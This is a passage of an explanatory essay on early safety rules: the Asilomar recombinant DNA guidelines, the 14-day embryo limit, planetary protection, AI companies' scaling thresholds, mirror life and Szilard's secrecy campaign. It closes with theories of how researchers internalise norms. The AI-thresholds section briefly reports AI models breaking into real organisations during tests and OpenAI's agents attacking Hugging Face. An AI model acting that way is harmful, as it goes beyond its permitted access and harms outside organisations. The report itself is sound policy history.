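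The weakened bacteria and vectors in the upper levels provided biological containment. A bacterium might need a nutrient available only in the laboratory, and a vector might be able to grow only in that bacterium. The organisers thought this could greatly reduce the risk because a cell would have to both escape and survive. With invented numbers, if one cell in 1,000 escapes from a laboratory and one escaped cell in a million survives, only one cell in a billion does both.

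Estimates of the risk from disabled bacteria depended heavily on measuring their survival correctly. Church and his colleagues later found that some disabled *E. coli* could live on nutrients from the broken cells of ordinary *E. coli*, which are common in sewers and the gut. If one escaped cell in 1,000 survived instead of one in a million, the risk would be 1,000 times higher than the designers had calculated. The organisers had told scientists to test these bacteria rigorously before relying on them, but evidently nobody had tested thoroughly enough for this means of survival.

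"Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" acknowledged how little was known about the risks. It called its risk categories interim, asked for continual reassessment and gave high priority to research on whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab. Precautions would start strict and change as people learned more. Defenders of early standards recommend provisional rules of this kind.

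### From recommendations to grant conditions

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the Asilomar conference ended. It prepared a draft that July, and 48 biologists complained that the committee had substantially lowered the safety standards. The committee then reviewed three drafts and produced a new version. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976.

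NIH could enforce the guidelines, which were neither a law nor a federal regulation, by withdrawing money from institutions that broke them. At first it also made institutions sign an agreement to comply. Companies without NIH grants were free to ignore the guidelines.

It is hard to know how often laboratories broke the rules. Berg told Grace that companies followed them more closely than almost any academic centre, which suggests that some universities did not fully comply. Losing an institution's grants was a severe penalty, but it could deter only people who thought NIH might find out.

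Some local governments went further. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned such research at Harvard and MIT for three months and then extended the ban to six. It also created a review board made up mostly of nonscientists.

### How the rules loosened

NIH paid for experiments to measure the risk, but Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, concluded that they left some central questions unanswered. The main evidence for relaxing the rules was that scientists had made huge numbers of recombinant organisms over several years without a known serious accident. Berg recalled that after a year or two most scientists thought the guidelines had probably been unnecessary.

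*Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes the historian of science Susan Wright, who wrote that NIH dismantled the controls about five years later "without anything like adequate knowledge of the hazards". In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. NIH had modified the guidelines nearly 30 times by 2010.

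Later changes loosened some rules and tightened others. NIH (2018) proposed removing the national advisory committee's remaining roles in gene transfer and biosafety, and NIH (2019) issued the final changes. But NIH (2024) added containment requirements for gene drive organisms, which scientists engineer to pass a chosen gene to most of their offspring.

### The committees that remain

Institutional biosafety committees now do much of the daily work, reviewing experiments at each university or laboratory. Under current rules (NIH, 2026), an institution that receives NIH support and works with recombinant DNA must register a committee and report changes in its membership every year. The committee needs NIH's permission before it lowers the containment level for any project, and the institution must report significant problems or accidents within 30 days. Since June 2025 institutions have also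 had to publish the minutes of committee meetings (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025).

In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease, toxins and other biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set a comment deadline of 19 October. The draft would let one committee member approve some lower-risk experiments for the whole committee. Institutions would no longer have to report minor incidents to NIH but would have to post all incident reports on a public website.

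The wider scope would correct an oddity in the original rules. For fifty years the guidelines applied to a technique, because that was what had worried people in 1974, although Church told Grace that natural disease-causing microbes were already riskier than any recombinant version of them. Other American rules cover some dangerous natural microbes, so the gap was smaller than this suggests. It still looks like a mild case of lock-in, because NIH repeatedly relaxed the precautions but kept applying them to the same technique.

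### Delays, habits and institutions

The clearest effect of the early rules was delay. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against regulation. He recalled waiting about two years to do the experiments he wanted, roughly the 23 months between the letter and the NIH guidelines. Other scientists waited less, because the Asilomar recommendations allowed most work to resume with precautions. Such evidence of delay is usually missing for robot standards.

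Changes in laboratory habits may have been more valuable. The new technique had attracted biochemists with no training in handling dangerous microbes. They sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth, and Berg remembered that experienced microbiologists were appalled to see students pour gallons of live culture down the drain. The guidelines forced these newcomers to learn safer methods, which protected them from ordinary germs too. Church thought the recommendations also led people to build slightly better facilities almost immediately.

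However, biologists had already begun paying more attention to safety. Laboratories used sealed glove boxes before 1975, and Berg had helped organise an earlier Asilomar conference, in January 1973, on the risks of working with tumour viruses. The 1975 conference and the guidelines probably sped up a change already under way. The improvement also does not show whether scientists had internalised the rules or were just complying.

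The longest-lasting effect was on institutions. The national advisory committee oversaw the field for decades, and the local committees still exist. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* traces the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide partly to the discussions at Asilomar. Scientists have also used the meeting as a model for discussions of synthetic biology, geoengineering, human gene editing and AI.

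### Was the danger real?

Supporters of the Asilomar approach point to its safety record. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If N experiments cause no incidents, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. Even if N is only 100 million, that rate is below about one in 33 million.

That estimate applies only to experiments people carried out and to harm that someone would have noticed. Krimsky pointed out that no programme monitored whether laboratory workers had caught infections from the organisms they handled. A large outbreak would probably have attracted attention, but a few mild infections might not have.

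We would also expect a good safety record if the hazard had always been tiny. In 1974, Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, argued that bacteria in the gut constantly pick up foreign DNA, so any combination that helped them spread would already be common. He thought only laboratory workers were at risk. Scientists now know that microbes take up foreign DNA all the time, and many of Berg's colleagues think they should have realised the danger was small.

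The strongest evidence for this view is that accidents did not become common after NIH loosened its containment rules. They should have if strict containment had been preventing frequent disasters. But scientists kept stricter precautions for the most dangerous organisms, so the record does not show that those precautions were unnecessary.

Berg answered that the committee had no data and chose the prudent course. Its members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but none could say the risk was zero. This is a reasonable defence of a short pause, but a weaker one of rules that continue for years, since people should have measured the risk by then.

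We also do not know whether the rules would have worked against a serious danger. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve that rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half the harm. If a single escape could destroy civilisation, the precautions delay the disaster by only about a month on average.

### Who was missing from the meeting

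The organisers excluded weapons and the ethics of human genetic engineering from the conference, as Baltimore announced at the opening session. One working group still urged governments to ban the military use of genetically altered microbes by treaty, and Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency about it after the meeting. The concern was justified, because reports after the Soviet Union collapsed revealed that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA. Church thought the participants should have worried about deliberate misuse. But they had no control over weapons programmes, and Berg and Baltimore believed the meeting succeeded because it kept to questions that scientists could answer.

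Most participants came from fields that would benefit from the research. Few were health scientists, and none represented environmental groups. Watson observed that scientists tended to be confident that their own experiments were safe, but not that their neighbours' were. Pollack admitted that he would probably have found a reason not to worry if his own work had depended on the technique.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object more broadly that a meeting like Asilomar lets experts define the problem and leaves the public to react. They draw on the scholar Ben Hurlbut, who argues that the public should help decide what a technology is for, so that the decision isn't left to people who may profit from it. In 2000, a group that included many of the original organisers met to reconsider the model. It agreed that the original approach no longer suited biotechnology and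 that future meetings needed a wider range of people.

The journalists at Asilomar made the discussion more open, and Berg credited them with keeping it from looking like a secret agreement among scientists. But the journalists could not set the agenda. The review board in Cambridge shows that local residents could take part in such decisions, though only after scientists had written the rules.

A 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary, The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology, took up another limitation. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* explains that the 1975 approach largely equated safety with containment. This makes little sense for modified crops or pollution-cleaning microbes, which are meant to be released. The 1975 participants were also considering experiments they could already do, unlike scientists now debating mirror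 life, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules.

### Shared norms or NIH money?

NIH deserves some of the credit given to scientists' self-restraint. It funded most American biological research, so almost every academic laboratory had a financial reason to follow its guidelines. But scientists complied with the 1974 pause before NIH had set any conditions, so funding cannot explain that.

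Companies followed the guidelines too, even when they received no NIH money. Berg thought they feared that local people would picket or shut down their laboratories if they ignored the rules, and that secure buildings would cost less than protests or closures. The scientists' restraint was also partly self-interested, because they worried about lawsuits and many wanted to regulate themselves before the government did.

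The pause was also much easier to accept than a permanent ban because it covered a short list of experiments, and scientists expected the conference to help decide when they could resume. It is good evidence that a small profession can postpone some of its work, but not that one would give up a valuable line of research indefinitely.

### What robotics shares and lacks

Robotics has no funder with NIH's influence. Companies, armed forces and many governments pay for the research, so a laboratory that dislikes one funder's conditions may find money elsewhere. A public agency could still set conditions on the projects it supports, and the British research councils behind the 2010 robotics principles were in a position to do so.

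Robotics is a much larger field than molecular biology was in 1974. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about technological risks, thinks a small field made agreement easier at Asilomar and that commercial competition would make it harder today. Berg agreed that economic interests were one reason the Asilomar model would not work as well now. Roboticists may have had a better chance of reaching a similar agreement in the early 2000s, when few groups were building robots to touch people, than in 2026, when humanoid manufacturers were competing for customers.

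Robotics most closely resembles recombinant DNA research in its use of laboratory containment. A university can test a robot arm behind a fence and relax the precautions as it measures speed and force, much as biologists planned to do with their four containment levels. Engineers can also test for harm more safely, by having a robot hit a crash-test dummy, whereas biologists could not safely release a microbe to see whether it caused an epidemic. The comparison with contained experiments ends when a robot leaves the laboratory to work among people, because a home robot, like a microbe designed for release, needs rules that work without a barrier.

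## Limits set years before anyone could reach them

Some groups have set limits that nobody could yet reach, which makes agreement easier because nobody has to give anything up at first. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, by contrast, restricted experiments they could already do. British law has banned growing a human embryo for more than 14 days since 1990, but scientists came close to that age only in 2016. Space scientists wrote rules against carrying microbes to other planets before anyone could land there, and in 2023 AI companies set thresholds for models they had not built. Since 2024 biologists have urged one another not to make mirror-image cells, which nobody yet knows how to make.

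### Why 14 days?

The Ethics Advisory Board, a US government committee, proposed the limit in 1979. According to BioEdge, the board reasoned that research in a dish should end at about the time an embryo normally finishes implanting in the womb. The limit had little to restrict at first. Kheriaty explains in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that the board's charter expired before it had approved any projects. Federal rules still required the board's approval, so the government could not fund such research until Congress repealed the requirement in 1993. Kheriaty opposes embryo research, but this part of his account is on record.

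In Britain, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), scientists must stop research on an embryo after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is a band of cells that marks the future head-to-tail axis of the body. The central nervous system starts to develop only after this stage.

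Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". According to Genetic Literacy Project's *It’s time to extend the limit on human embryo research* (2021), some critics think the number was simply a compromise that allowed research when opposition was strong. These explanations are compatible. The committee based the limit on an approximate biological stage and set it as a whole number of days, which inspectors could check in a laboratory's records.

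The limit on how long embryos may be grown is an unusual early standard because its purpose is mainly moral. Engineers could test ISO's force limits for robots by pressing on volunteers, but no experiment can show how long it is acceptable to grow an embryo, so better measurements would not settle an argument about changing the limit.

### The experiments of 2016

Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, calls the 14-day rule remarkable for lasting well over three decades. For most of that time, though, it was easy to obey because no method could keep an embryo alive in a dish for close to two weeks.

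In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew human embryos using a method that researchers had tested on mice two years earlier. The embryos kept growing on the surface of the dish after seven days and still appeared to be developing after 12 to 13 days, according to a news report on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The researchers then destroyed them to stay within the 14-day limit. British law applied to the Cambridge team, while the New York team was following professional guidelines because the United States had no federal law setting the limit.

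In 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, reported that scientists were destroying embryos at 14 days because the law required it, and no longer because their methods failed.

Calls to change the limit began the week the results appeared. BioEdge reported that a bioethicist named Harris argued for a 21-day limit and dismissed the original rule as the product of an outmoded value system. Nothing about a 14-day-old embryo had changed, but scientists could now learn something by continuing past that point, and the rule prevented it.

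That is a good reason to reconsider a compromise between research and respect for embryos, since one of the two now carries more weight. It is a weaker reason to move a moral boundary, because a limit never prevents anything for long if people extend it whenever scientists reach it.

### From 14 days to 28

On 26 May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its fixed limit on human embryo research without setting a new one. Its guidelines had previously told scientists to stop after two weeks, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021). Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist who supported the change, told Courthouse News that reviewers should judge each proposal individually, considering the value of the information and whether scientists could get it another way. He thought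 research beyond two weeks might help explain recurring miscarriages and heart and spine defects.

The change replaced a fixed limit with a process, as defenders of early rules often recommend. But with a process, outsiders have no obvious point at which to object. A long-standing member of the society wrote in *Weekly reads* (2025) that leaving the limit open-ended had seemed unnecessarily risky. The new guidelines also could not override national laws. France, for example, still forbids growing an embryo beyond 14 days, according to Agence de la biomédecine's *Legal framework*.

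Most later proposals again set the limit as a number of days. The Dutch Health Council recommended 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports. In 2025 a group of experts published a road map in *Nature* for extending the limit to 28 days. They chose that point because the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, has closed by then, which would give scientists a clear stage at which to stop.

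Like Warnock's argument, the new one relies on a visible stage of development and a round number of days. But in 1984 the absence of a nervous system was a reason to permit research up to day 14, whereas the 28-day proposal would let scientists watch the nervous system begin to form. Supporters therefore need to argue that its first stages do not matter morally, or that the medical benefits outweigh the moral concern. Pointing out that the 14-day limit was partly arbitrary does not settle this, because someone could say the same about 28 days.

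Legislators have moved more slowly than advisers. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, but it kept the 14-day limit, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Scientists could previously use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were already too old to show what happens just after fertilisation. BioNews' *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads* notes that lawmakers had described the ban on creating embryos as temporary but had not lifted it. A provisional rule can evidently last a long time when changing it requires a majority on a divisive subject.

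In Britain, the Nuffield Council planned to publish a review of the limit in autumn 2026, after consulting a citizens' summit of more than 100 people. Its director, Danielle Hamm, had warned that the country risked falling behind in fertility research if the law did not keep up (BioNews, *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*).

Scientists can now study early development in a way that the limit does not clearly cover, by growing stem cells into structures that imitate an embryo without fertilising an egg. British embryo law does not regulate these models, although they may one day closely resemble real embryos or even develop a capacity for pain. Two British organisations published a voluntary code for them in 2024. Australian regulators interpreted their country's law as treating such models like embryos, which the Nuffield Council says effectively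 halted the research. Warnock's committee had chosen a limit that was easy to count, but it could not have known what people would later need to apply it to.

### Microbes on the way to other planets

Planetary protection means preventing spacecraft from carrying living organisms between worlds. Biologists raised the problem soon after the first satellite went up in October 1957. They feared that microbes from Earth might grow on Mars and destroy any native life or be mistaken for it. An international scientific committee on contamination met in 1958, and the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which coordinates space science between countries, took over the subject.

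In 1964, before any spacecraft had landed on Mars, COSPAR recommended that a probe meant to land on a planet have less than one chance in 10,000 of carrying a single live organism. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 required countries to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds but set no numerical limit.

The American Ranger probes, meant to photograph the Moon and hit it, showed how much such a rule could harm a project. *Lunar Impact*, R. Cargill Hall's 1977 history of the project for NASA, the US space agency, describes the dispute over heating the probes' components to 125°C for 24 hours to kill microbes. Three of the heated probes failed in 1962. Ranger 3 missed the Moon, Ranger 4 crashed there without sending back any pictures, and Ranger 5 lost power. A review board recommended ending the heating because it might have made electronic parts less reliable, and NASA agreed.

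The evidence that heat sterilisation had caused the Ranger failures was only circumstantial. A guidance fault in the launch rocket, unrelated to sterilisation, sent Ranger 3 off course. Ranger 6 flew without heat treatment in 1964 and still failed because its cameras did not work. Ranger 7 succeeded that July, but engineers had made many other changes by then, so its success does not show that heat had been the problem.

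NASA designed the two Viking landers from the start to withstand sterilisation and baked each one, sealed in a capsule, at more than 110°C for over a day. Both landed on Mars in 1976 and worked for years. A spacecraft could therefore survive the heat and still work reliably, at considerable expense, if engineers knew about the requirement before choosing the parts. A strict rule also made little sense for the Moon, which has no air and where microbes were very unlikely to grow.

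Setting a limit for Mars required scientists to estimate things they had not observed. A simple version of their calculation is:

Expected contaminations = N × s × r × g

The estimated chance of contamination is N × s × r × g, where N is the number of microbes on the spacecraft, s the fraction that survive the journey, r the chance that a survivor reaches a suitable place, and g the chance that it grows there. With invented values of 300,000 microbes, s = 1/1,000, r = 1/10,000 and g = 1/100, the result is three in 10,000. If g is 1/10, it rises to three in 1,000. Scientists disagreed about the chance of growth by far more than a factor of ten, so a precise-looking limit depended largely on a guess. In 1984 COSPAR moved away from this method and sorted missions into categories by destination and whether they would land.

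The rules still affect missions. An ordinary Mars lander may carry no more than 300,000 heat-resistant bacterial spores on its surfaces, a figure based on how clean the Viking landers were before NASA baked them to sterilize them. NASA destroyed two working spacecraft, Galileo in Jupiter's atmosphere in 2003 and Cassini in Saturn's in 2017, so that they could not later crash into moons that might support life. The rules changed how both missions ended, because controllers could have left the spacecraft in orbit.

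Engineers preparing the Curiosity rover for its 2011 launch departed from the agreed procedure by opening a sterile box and fitting a drill bit in advance. NASA responded by changing the rover's category, which barred it from places where Earth microbes might grow, and went ahead with the launch.

NASA relaxed its rules for the Moon in 2020. It now requires almost nothing of missions to most of the surface and mainly asks for records from missions to sensitive places, such as the permanently dark craters near the poles. A crewed mission to Mars could not meet a limit written for robots, because each astronaut carries trillions of microbes and cannot be sterilized with heat.

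### Thresholds that AI companies wrote for themselves

Only Parliament can change Britain's embryo limit, and scientists from many countries decide COSPAR's policy, but AI companies can revise their own thresholds. Two of these companies published thresholds in 2023, before any of their models had crossed the more serious ones.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The policy committed the company to pause training or delay releases if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It first placed a substantial burden on the company in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold for helping people make weapons. Anthropic therefore added stricter protections and released the model. It did not have to pause, because the policy allowed development to continue as long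 as the protections were ready.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic thus removed the strongest part of its limit before that part had ever required it to stop. That August, the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The pause shows that Anthropic was still willing to stop, but it was responding to accidents rather than to a threshold set in advance.

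OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four levels of risk from low to critical. The company could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower. A new edition in April 2025 relaxed the release rule, allowing OpenAI to release a model with high capability if the safeguards were sufficient. If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which broadly meant that it could attack well-defended systems without human help, the company had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could also adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protection.

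On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and two days later it began to release the model. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

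Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on whether those safeguards were adequate, and the framework left that judgement to OpenAI. The framework's wording may also have changed, since Axios reported on 18 August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. The threshold seems to have delayed a release and restricted access to it, but not prevented it. An attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, Hugging Face, in July could also explain the delay.

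Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop, while OpenAI kept a threshold and announced crossing it. But both companies had made their commitments depend partly on what competitors did, and such limits weaken as competition intensifies. The 14-day rule has lasted through ten years of pressure to change it, probably in part because the scientists it restricts cannot change the law themselves.

### Cells nobody can make yet

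Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each, such as "left-handed" amino acids in proteins. A mirror cell would contain the opposite form of every such molecule.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Two of them write in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some had spent years working towards the technology. The group estimated that mirror bacteria could be built within 10 to 30 years. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

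The danger comes from the way molecules bind to one another by shape. Antibodies might not work against a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it. It would struggle to digest many ordinary nutrients, but some bacteria can live on simple chemicals that have no left or right form. A mirror version of such a bacterium could multiply with few natural enemies.

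David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that the threat from mirror life is so serious. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, he argues that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He considers drug-resistant natural microbes a greater risk. His points about antibiotics are more helpful for treating people than for protecting wild plants and animals, which nobody could treat on a large scale.

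Researchers can test some of the disputed claims without making a mirror cell. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is offering grants for experiments on how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work.

The effort has so far produced many statements and few binding rules. Participants at the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience,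 was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once. Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that scientists increasingly agreed but policymakers had not yet made commitments. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

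Almost everyone can accept a ban on making a finished mirror cell because no group is known to be trying to make one. People disagree about how far short of that research should stop, particularly when it comes to the ribosome, which assembles proteins in every living cell. A ribosome contains more than 50 proteins folded together with RNA, and nobody has made a synthetic one that works well enough for a cell. Some researchers want a mirror version because it would make it easier to manufacture useful mirror proteins, which could become drugs that last longer in the body.

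Fady would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, though he could accept one if its makers never put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, whose company develops mirror proteins, does not want the limit set just before the final step, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. An earlier limit leaves more room for mistakes, but it would also take effect sooner and restrict people doing useful work, so the ribosome will test the scientists' restraint better than the cell does.

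The warning has already had an effect that robot charters did not, because several of the scientists who signed it gave up their long-term goal of creating mirror organisms after studying the danger. They were at least ten years from reaching that goal, so they lost less than the embryo researchers who had living specimens in a dish in 2016. Further proposals would make the norm enforceable, for example through the international treaty against biological weapons or limits on the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell.

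### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Physicists faced a similar choice before the Second World War. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and saw that it could lead to explosives. Few of his colleagues took the idea seriously, since nobody had yet discovered fission. Szilard wanted to keep the patent secret. The British War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, according to the notes to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016).

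After the discovery of fission in late 1938, Szilard and several other physicists asked colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined, and his group published important measurements in spring 1939. Enrico Fermi was also reluctant, but he eventually withheld a new measurement showing that carbon absorbs few of the neutrons that drive a chain reaction, which meant a reactor could use carbon to slow neutrons and keep the reaction going. By 1940 the US National Academy of Sciences was working with journals to hold back sensitive papers.

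Fermi's decision shows the norm was binding, since he would otherwise have published his result. It is much harder to say what the secrecy achieved. Germany did not build a bomb, but its project also suffered from shortages, bombing and scientific mistakes. Szilard's aim was narrower than preventing nuclear weapons altogether, and in 1939 he helped persuade the American government to study them.

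### Which early rules do people remember?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected Szilard's efforts while looking for past cases that resemble work on AI risk. It used six criteria:

- The danger is unlike earlier problems.
- Highly qualified scientists are not very concerned.
- The prediction is complicated.
- The response is useful only against that danger.
- People get little feedback on whether the response is working.
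- Action begins at least 15 years before the expected event.

Few of these limits meet all six criteria. The 14-day rule dates from 1984, 32 years before experiments approached it, but nobody at the time had predicted when that would happen. The limit on mirror life fails the second criterion because leading scientists warned of the danger. OpenAI's Critical threshold fails the last because the company reached it less than three years after publishing its framework.

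The group's own four examples are narrower still, as they all concern nuclear weapons: Szilard's patent, his later secrecy campaign, his and Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, and a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. These warnings are easy to find, probably because the danger became real and famous. Similar efforts against a danger that never appeared would be much harder to trace. The page also covers only how well the examples fit the criteria, not how often such efforts succeed.

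In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Jia Yuan Loke searched more widely for cases in which scientists or companies had coordinated to reduce a risk with little government involvement. Loke found 20 leads, spent one or two hours on each, and scored how closely it resembled AI development. Six were similar enough and well enough documented to compare. Loke judged Szilard's campaign and Asilomar the most successful. Efforts in nanotechnology and synthetic biology did badly, though companies that make DNA to order did agree to screen orders and customers.

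Such efforts seemed more likely when the risk was prominent, the government might otherwise step in, the field was small, and both respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported the effort. No condition was decisive. Szilard's campaign, for example, succeeded without any obvious threat of regulation. The size of the field may explain more, since Szilard could approach many of the important physicists personally, and four companies controlled 80% of the market for made-to-order DNA.

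Loke was cautious about these results, and there are two further reasons for caution. People made an effort in all six cases, so finding out whether a small field makes an effort more likely would also require counting the small fields that faced a risk and did nothing. The cases are also not fully independent, because several come from biotechnology, where people knew about Asilomar.

Early rules can seem much more effective than they were if histories mention successes more often than failures. Suppose that only 10 of 100 early rules changed research. If histories mention 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, a reader will find eight successes and nine failures, which suggests a success rate of 47% instead of 10%.

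Failures can also be memorable, as Ranger's heat sterilisation was, so the bias does not always favour success. In both kinds of famous case, the rule eventually disrupted someone's work. Historians have little reason to write about a limit that nobody ever reaches, because it leads to no destroyed embryos, delayed launches or angry scientists. South Korea's unfinished robot charter is known mainly because newspapers announced it in advance.

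A historian could test this more fairly by choosing which rules to study before looking at their results. They could take every resolution on contamination that COSPAR passed in the 1960s, or every threshold that AI companies published in 2023, and record whether anyone reached it and what they did next. The AI thresholds would be easier to work with because the documents are recent and the companies number them by version.

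## How researchers come to accept safety standards as their own

British scientists can obey the 14-day limit on growing human embryos without agreeing with it, because it is the law. Robot standards can rarely be enforced this way in university laboratories, where few inspectors check how fast a robot arm moves. A standard is more likely to change what happens there if researchers internalise it, meaning they follow it even when nobody checks because they think it is right or part of good work.

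### Three reasons to follow a rule

Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, summarises a theory he developed in the 1950s to explain why people accept influence from others. He was a social psychologist at Harvard, and he distinguished three processes:

- **Compliance:** people go along with a demand to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval.
- **Identification:** they do so to maintain a relationship with a person or group that is part of how they see themselves.
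- **Internalisation:** they do so because the behaviour fits their own values.

Suppose a doctoral student keeps a robot arm below 0.25 metres per second whenever someone stands near it. She may be complying because the safety officer might check. She may identify with her research group, which prides itself on working that way. Or she may have internalised the limit because she thinks a careful engineer would not risk a colleague's hand. Her behaviour looks the same in each case, but the theory predicts that it will differ when the conditions change.

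| Process | Someone is checking | Nobody checks, but she is thinking of the group | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Follows the rule | Does not | Does not |
| Identification | Follows the rule | Follows the rule | Does not |
| Internalisation | Follows the rule | Follows the rule | Follows the rule |

In 1958 Kelman published an experiment that tested this pattern. Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control things the students needed, another was attractive to them, a third was credible, and the fourth was none of these. The students then answered three questionnaires. The speaker could see their answers to one. For another, the speaker could not see their answers but was still on their minds, and for the last, the speaker was not on their minds and could not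 see their answers. The powerful speaker influenced the students' answers only when he could see them, the attractive speaker only when the students were thinking of him, and the credible speaker in all three conditions.

That experiment measured opinions about a recording, and working habits may be harder to change. Kelman also points out that other pressures can override internalised behaviour, so a student who speeds up the arm the night before a deadline may still believe in the speed limit.

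The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in which norms spread between countries, rather than between individuals. In the first, emergence, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. Once enough have done so, a cascade begins, and others follow quickly because they want to conform, gain legitimacy or be well thought of. In the last, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed 82 years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over the first 20 countries, but about 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Many norms never reach the cascade stage, including the British robotics principles of 2010, even though they had respected supporters.

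Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of countries, but applying that figure to laboratories would require evidence. They also describe an internalised norm as almost automatic, while Kelman expected internalised behaviour to be flexible because people connect it to their other values. A researcher who tests the emergency stop every morning out of habit has internalised the rule in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, but she may not think to ask what the stop would do to a humanoid that needs power to stay upright.

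### Baum's argument about motives

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) applies a similar distinction to AI researchers. Extrinsic measures, such as regulations and incentives, push researchers towards safe designs even if they do not want them. Intrinsic measures make researchers want such designs, for example through social norms or messages from people they respect. Baum thought that earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones were at least as important.

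He also claims that researchers' motives can decide whether an extrinsic measure works. People generally clean up after their dogs where the law requires it, although the authorities rarely enforce the law. A rule can also backfire. Some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning, because it would turn the act into a protest against censorship. A safety rule that AI researchers saw as an attack on their freedom might similarly make them less careful.

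These examples come from outside AI because, as Baum acknowledges, there was little research on promoting beneficial AI. They make his claim plausible but do not test it. The claim is probably most accurate where enforcement is weak. It hardly mattered whether a college agreed with the Atomic Energy Commission's conditions when the commission could withhold fuel for the college's reactor. Researchers' attitudes matter much more in robotics, where a laboratory can buy its parts from anyone.

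### Do roboticists know the rules?

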